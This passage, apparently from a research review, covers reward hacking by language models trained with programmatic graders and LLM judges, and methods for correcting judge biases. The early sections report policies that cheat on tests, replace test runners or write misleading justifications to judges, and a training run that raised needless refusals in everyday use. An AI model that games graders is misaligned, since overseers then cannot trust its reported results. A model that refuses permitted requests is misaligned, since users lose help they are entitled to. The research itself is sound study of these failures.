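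The researchers think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to obtain reward. Højmark and colleagues' results for cheating versions of the same two open models seem to support a general drive, at least for gpt-oss-120b. Both findings could be right, because a preference for the grader's coding style doesn't require searching for new exploits, and the coding tasks resembled the models' training.

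It is unclear why misalignment appeared in Anthropic's model and not in Yudelson and Ivanov's open models. The open models can become misaligned, since both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples. The synthetic documents may have led Anthropic's model to represent cheating as a single trait associated with malice. But Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also found some misalignment when they encouraged cheating with prompts instead of documents, so the documents are not essential. Yudelson and Ivanov add that their training may have been too short or too focused on software engineering.

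Even the tendency to cheat does not always transfer. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b both found about 35 per cent of the exploits. Without that request, gpt-oss-20b still cheated in about 25 per cent of cases, while the Qwen model cheated in fewer than 5 per cent.

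The Qwen model thus had the skill but rarely used it unprompted. These transfer figures come from models trained to imitate examples, so they may not predict the effects of reinforcement learning. Differences between model families still matter for research on learned judges, much of which uses Qwen policies. If these policies are less likely than other models to exploit graders in new settings, such experiments would understate how much transfer occurs in those other models.

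In nearly all these studies of cheating, the reward came from a program, such as a set of software tests. None compared programmed graders with learned judges, so the results may not carry over to learned judges. A policy that replaces the program running its tests departs from the task in a way it can recognise, and it sometimes describes this as cheating. A policy that exploits an LLM judge may only write slightly more confident solutions with the same mistakes. If the spread of misalignment depends on the model treating its behaviour as a violation, the policy that exploits a judge in this way should be less at risk. Policies that wrote false justifications to their judge, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, are closer to open cheating and would better test whether the results carry over.

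### Good traits that spread

The habits that spread can also be ones the developer wants. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which describes an experiment by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 fields, from medicine to engineering, each with its own criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier really exists, and the model should retract the claim instead of defending it.

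These conversations made up 5 per cent of the data for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same computing power. The model trained with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

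A narrower version that used only conversations about health still did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, most of them outside medicine. This version's score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Another version left out health and science but still improved on health evaluations. So the gains extend well beyond the rewarded subjects, as the harms did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

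To test whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven of them. What a grader rewards can thus change a model's behaviour broadly, even when it scores only a twentieth of the training data. A bias in such a grader could presumably spread as easily as the traits it was meant to encourage.

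High scores on these evaluations do not prove that the model acquired the traits. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model would also do well on an alignment evaluation, because it would do whatever the evaluation appears to reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the model had merely learned to recognise evaluations, by examining 16 evaluations, out of the 53, that use data from real users. The model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the whole improvement depends on recognising artificial tests, though part of it may.

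The trained model was also harder to push towards harmful behaviour. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it gave worse health answers, but its scores on general alignment tests fell far less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had undergone no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the rewarded traits.

The training also raised the refusal rate, from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, because the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only requests that both models had answered. Some of the extra refusals on the alignment evaluations are appropriate, since many of those requests are harmful. The increase in everyday conversations is harder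 to defend and may be another habit that spread beyond the setting that rewarded it.

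## Correcting a biased judge, and the biases that replace the one removed

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by removing the reward that favoured them. Few developers can do that with a judge that is biased but otherwise useful, so they try to remove only the bias. They can edit the judge's score, combine several judges, retrain the judge, or give it a reference answer or a list of criteria. All of these can reduce a known error, but the policy still learns to exploit the remaining errors, and a correction can itself give the policy a new bad habit.

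### Subtracting a feature from the score

The most direct remedy is to estimate how much a feature adds to the score and take that amount away. Let Φ be a list of measurable features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as an answer's length. Lamparth and colleagues define the judge's *reliance* on these features as the coefficients of the linear formula that best predicts its scores on the audit distribution:

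$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{audit}}[\Phi\,\tilde r]$$

To remove feature i, the developer replaces the judge's score with

$$\tilde r'(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If the judge's score rises by 0.5 for every 100 extra words when the other features stay the same, the corrected judge deducts 0.5 per 100 words. Its reliance on length over the audit answers is then exactly zero, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so the corrected judge is bound to pass a test for length bias on the same answers.

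The coefficient can still be wrong for training, which compares answers to the same question. Suppose a judge gives 1 point to both answers to an easy question, which are 100 and 200 words long, and 3 points to both answers to a hard question, which are 500 and 600 words long. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.47 per 100 words. After the developer subtracts this trend, the longer answer to each question scores about 0.47 below the shorter one, so the correction has created a bias against length.

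Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they tested a method published by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward and subtracts it. They corrected five reward models this way and used each to pick the best of several answers. Across all answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. The quality of the chosen answers fell in some cases and rose in others, and two of the declines were larger than sampling noise.

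Fein and colleagues subtract a direction in the reward model's internal state instead. They collect the final internal states for answers with a feature and for matching answers without it, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of each internal state h that lies along p:

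$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With α = 1, as in most of the experiments, this *null-space projection* removes the entire component of h along p. If the reward model computes its score as wᵀh, the projection lowers the score by α(wᵀp)(pᵀh). It therefore also subtracts a feature from the score, but doesn't require a formula for the feature or a coefficient fitted to rewards.

For example, let the first coordinate of h encode verbosity and the second correctness, with w = (0.5, 1). A verbose wrong answer at (4, 1) scores 3.0 and a concise correct one at (1, 2) scores 2.5. Without the first coordinate, the wrong answer scores 1 and the correct one scores higher, at 2.

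Fein and colleagues' method narrowed the length gap in DeBERTa, which favoured long answers, and in the newer reward models, which penalised them, without making any of them less accurate on concise answers. More surprisingly, after the correction every reward model preferred plain answers on questions where it ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers where it did not. This suggests that the reward models already contained some signal of their uncertainty, which a general bias against hedging had masked. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly.

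The method also reduced position bias, but it did not solve sycophancy or the sensitivity to particular models' writing styles. Deleting a direction that encodes agreement with the user probably discards useful evidence, because the direction is also present when the user is right. Lamparth and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the method, later re-tested it on five reward models, using each to select the best of several answers. True quality improved with four of the models and fell with the fifth.

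### Combining several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges requires no knowledge of their biases. If each of K judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With ρ at 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60 per cent of its original value, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50 per cent because the judges share the remaining error.

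Two more cautious rules are to use the lowest score in the group or to subtract a penalty when the judges disagree. Coste and colleagues tested both in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with a design like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The rules almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues also found in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles helped, and more so when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs, but policies still exploited errors that all the models shared.

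Cautious rules rely on disagreement between judges as a warning, so they miss a bias that the judges share. Yue and Vance's vote of five judges failed because most of the judges rejected the same right answers about former capitals. Judges from different developers may offer more protection than several copies of one judge, but judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers that Zhou's policy learned to write.

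### Retraining the judge

A judge that has become unreliable on the policy's new answers can be retrained on labels for those answers. Christiano and colleagues retrained theirs continually in their Atari experiments, and Gao and colleagues estimated that doing so would recover part of the loss from over-optimisation. The new labels must come from someone who does not share the judge's bias, or retraining will reinforce it. Retraining can also correct an exploit only after the policy has begun to use it, because the exploit does not appear in the new data until then.

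Zhou and colleagues train the judge to resist biases before it is used. They add a biasing feature, such as an appeal to authority, to the worse answer in each pair. Judges that write out a verdict learn to choose the better answer through reinforcement learning, while judges that give only a score learn through a contrastive loss that pushes the better answer's score above the others. They report a substantial reduction in bias with little loss of general ability. However, they built the training examples and the benchmark from the same list of biases, so the result is weak evidence that the method reduces biases not on the list.

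Another method, RRM, adds training pairs in which one answer was written for a different prompt and is always labelled as worse. Some of these losing answers are well formatted, which weakens the link between formatting and reward. Lamparth and colleagues note that RRM's guarantee depends on assumptions about what causes people's preferences. Answers to the wrong prompt are also easy to reject, so a judge may not learn much from these pairs about how to compare two relevant answers that differ in style.

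### Reference answers and rubrics

A judge that sees a correct answer needs less knowledge of its own. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies trained with the Qwen judge did better than policies trained on their own votes when the judge saw the correct answer. In Zhou's experiments, even a reference answer that the judge wrote itself prevented nearly all false accepts, provided the judge could solve the problem.

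A judge given a reference answer can still be exploited. Some of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted replies with no mathematical content even though the judges' prompt included the correct answer. A reference can also make a judge too strict, because it is usually one of several acceptable answers. For an essay or a piece of advice, there may be no useful reference.

For such tasks, developers can replace the overall verdict with a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria that the judge checks one by one. If c_k is 1 when an answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, the reward is

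$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)$$

where the weights w_k reflect each criterion's importance. A narrow question such as "Does the reply give the maximum dose?" leaves less room for a general preference for confident prose. Jagadeesh and colleagues' training on beneficial traits used separate criteria for each conversation, so specific criteria can produce a reward that generalises well.

A policy trained on a rubric may still collect the easy points and neglect the difficult ones. Suppose a medical rubric gives 3 points for the right diagnosis and 1 point each for empathy, a list of side effects and advice on when to see a doctor. A policy that rarely finds the right diagnosis can still raise its reward from 0 to 3 by adding three stock sentences. Even if each criterion is sensible and the judge scores each one correctly, the total can reward an answer that fails at its main task, the diagnosis.

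Rubrics also do not remove the biases of the judge that applies them. When one of Liu, Yu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges used criteria written by the gold judge, its scores moved closer to the gold judge's, but the policies trained with it still over-optimised. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, an evaluator that used the same rubric as the training reward tracked the proxy reward, so it was not an independent check.

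Rewriting the rubric has limits too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference scores. The improvements levelled off over six rounds, and the only change that reliably helped was fixing the order of the parts of the judge's output. An early prototype replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the system recorded a default rating of 3 each time, yet the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. This is only indirect evidence about rubrics in reinforcement learning, because the system optimised prompts rather than training a policy, and most of the reference scores came from another model.

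### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Even a correction that achieves its immediate aim can harm the policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The judge was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from its score:

$$\tilde r'(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

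where n(y) is the number of tokens in the answer. They ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, an answer gains 2 points by being 25 tokens shorter, which is a large lead under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
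| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The AUROC is the same measure as the AUC of Wang's judges, applied to the policy's stated confidence. A value of 0.5 would mean that this confidence is uninformative. Training without the penalty left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning in general.

Removing one bias moves the optimisation pressure to a correlated feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call *bias substitution*. For example, caveats make an answer longer, and reward models already tend to score them lower. At λ = 8, leaving out a ten-token caveat avoids a length penalty of 0.8 points, as well as whatever the judge would have deducted for hesitation.

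The harm also extended beyond the training task. The policy was trained on general requests, but it became less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy did not change on MMLU, where it only has to choose among given options, and its sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount. A developer who checked only length, MMLU and sycophancy would have concluded that the correction had worked.

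This experiment shows that the penalty caused the damage, but the mechanism is less certain. A rise of 0.04 in stated confidence does not explain a 15-point fall in accuracy, because an overconfident policy can still answer correctly. Shorter answers may have left the policy less room to retrieve relevant facts before giving a final answer. The researchers also set the size of the penalty, λ, in advance instead of estimating it from the judge's reliance on length, so some of the harm may have come from a penalty that was too large. They tested only one combination of policy and judge.

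### Possible outcomes of a correction

To describe the possible results, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, π trained with the original judge and π′ trained with the corrected one. They measure the change in true reward and the change in every spurious feature φ_j that the correction did not target:

$$\Delta J = J(\pi',r) - J(\pi,r), \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

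| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO experiment is a case of harmful substitution if we treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward. Contaminated success is easy to miss because the policy really has improved, and its new habit shows up only if someone measures it.

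Overcorrection can happen in two ways. The developer may subtract too much of a feature that is truly spurious, or remove a feature that was partly useful, such as the extra explanation in a longer answer. One can often tell these apart by training with only a fraction c of the correction:

$$\tilde r_c(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - c\,g_i\,\phi_i(x,y), \qquad 0<c<1$$

If some value of c gives a better policy than the uncorrected judge does, the full correction was too strong. Otherwise, weakening the correction will not help.

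The outcome can also depend on the answers used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a judge whose preference for a spurious feature followed a curve, then estimated its reliance on the feature by fitting a straight line. The estimate was 1.0 when they fitted the line around the centre of the curve and −1.4 when they fitted it around much lower values, so the correction penalised the feature in the first case and rewarded it in the second. True reward fell by 0.10 with the penalty and rose by 0.14 with the bonus, although the judge, the starting policy and the true reward function were the same. In practice, corrections fitted to human labels and to labels from an LLM judge could differ in a similar way.

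### Identical audits, different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish successful removal from contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, and it holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited answer.

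The proof uses an example with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original judge adds up all three features, and the corrected judge adds up only confidence and quality. The features are independent and normally distributed on the audit answers, so the correction appears to work perfectly.

The starting policy's answers can have different correlations. If Σ is the matrix of these correlations and a judge gives the features the weights c, the features of the optimal policy's answers have the averages Σc/β. Let ρ₁₂ be the correlation of length with confidence and ρ₁₃ that of length with quality. Removing length from the judge's score then changes the policy by

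$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\rho_{13}}{\beta}$$

With β = 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

| Length and confidence (ρ₁₂) | Length and quality (ρ₁₃) | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
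| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit contains the same answers, features, scores and true rewards in all four rows. The outcomes differ because shortening an answer has different side effects for each starting policy. In the third row, short answers are usually more confident and slightly worse, so when the judge stops rewarding length, the policy's answers become more confident and lose quality.

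The table differs from the published proof only in the sign of ρ₁₂ in the second and third cases. Lamparth and colleagues set it to +0.5, which makes confidence fall when the correction removes length. Their definition still counts this as substitution, because it covers any change in another spurious feature, even a reduction. The proof works with either sign, but the word "substitution" fits only the negative one, which also matches their GRPO experiment.

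### How far the argument reaches

The theorem compares different starting policies with one fixed audit. It describes the position of someone who publishes a reward model or a benchmark without knowing which policies others will train. A developer usually knows the starting policy and can audit the judge on that policy's own answers. In principle, this is enough to predict the optimal policy. One samples answers y₁, y₂ and so on to a question, and estimates the average of any quantity f after training as

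$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[f] \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x,y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\big(\tilde r'(x,y_i)/\beta\big)$$

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. A small β makes the problem severe. With β at 0.02, the value in the length experiment, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 5 × 10²¹, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring answer in the sample.

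The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and a run of 600 steps probably doesn't reach it. The classification of outcomes doesn't need this assumption, because one can compare any two trained policies.

The proof also constructs cases in which an audit fails, but does not estimate how common they are. Wen, Lou and colleagues' experiments found a link between benchmark accuracy and training results, which suggests that audits carry some information. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a good audit score can still be a reason to try a correction.

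Even when two features are correlated, penalising one does not always lead the policy to adopt the other. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

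Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the auditor can distinguish the outcomes once they can examine the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those answers provide ΔJ and every Δ_j. These quantities are hard to measure in practice, because the developer needs a trustworthy estimate of true reward, which the judge was meant to replace, and a list of the features that count as spurious. Preference data cannot fully determine that list. A feature such as length, which is partly useful, would normally count as relevant, so the test would ignore a shift towards it.

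### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been successfully removed. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only in the new tests described above. Another 12 found an improvement in the trained or selected answers but did not report how a stated set of other features changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on such answers.

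Missing evidence does not mean that these corrections failed. The 12 papers with improvements may include clean successes, and a developer who cares only about overall quality might accept a success contaminated by another bias. The omission is more worrying for length penalties, which are likely to discourage hedging, because none of the 30 papers measured how confident the optimised policy's answers were.

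### Checks before and after training

The most important check on a corrected judge is to optimise a policy against it and score the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with both the original and the corrected judge, using best-of-n sampling or short reinforcement learning runs, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Best-of-n sampling takes little compute but optimises only weakly against the judge. Picking the best of 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 1.8, and an exploit may appear only at a much larger divergence. Short training runs can also miss exploits that appear late. Cheng and colleagues' policy, for example, began to exploit its process reward model only at step 270.

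The grader for this check should not use the same instructions, rubric or feedback as the training reward. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not meet this condition, because it relied partly on the kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the sycophancy. In the length experiment, TriviaQA's answer key provided an independent measure. For open-ended writing, people who did not label the judge's training data may be the best available substitute.

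Developers should also track several features, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Small changes will occur by chance, so they treat a change as real only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. With ten independent features and a 5 per cent error rate for each, there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Tracking more features therefore catches more replacement biases but also produces more false alarms, and it still misses changes in any feature that isn't tracked.

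The spread of the judge's scores is also worth reporting. If a correction shrinks all the differences between scores by the same factor, ranking accuracy stays the same, but training proceeds as if β, the weight on the KL penalty, were larger. The policy's behaviour may then change because optimisation is weaker rather than because the bias was removed.

False rejects can be easier to find before training than false accepts, because they can affect right answers that the starting policy already gives often, while a false accept may involve an answer it almost never writes. Yue and Vance's count of rejections by kind of question can reveal false rejects without any reinforcement learning, but it requires labels for at least a sample of the right answers.

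The groups must be narrow to reveal the problem, so they are small. Llama gave only 12 right answers about former capitals, and the strict judge rejected 11 of them. If the judge had rejected right answers at random, at the minimum rate of 58 per cent that its cut required, it would have rejected at least 11 of the 12 about 1.4 per cent of the time. A developer who examined 50 groups of this size would expect 0.7 of them to look this bad by chance. The next step is to write more questions of the suspicious kind and run the judge on those, because a random cluster of rejections should disappear in the larger sample and a real bias should remain.
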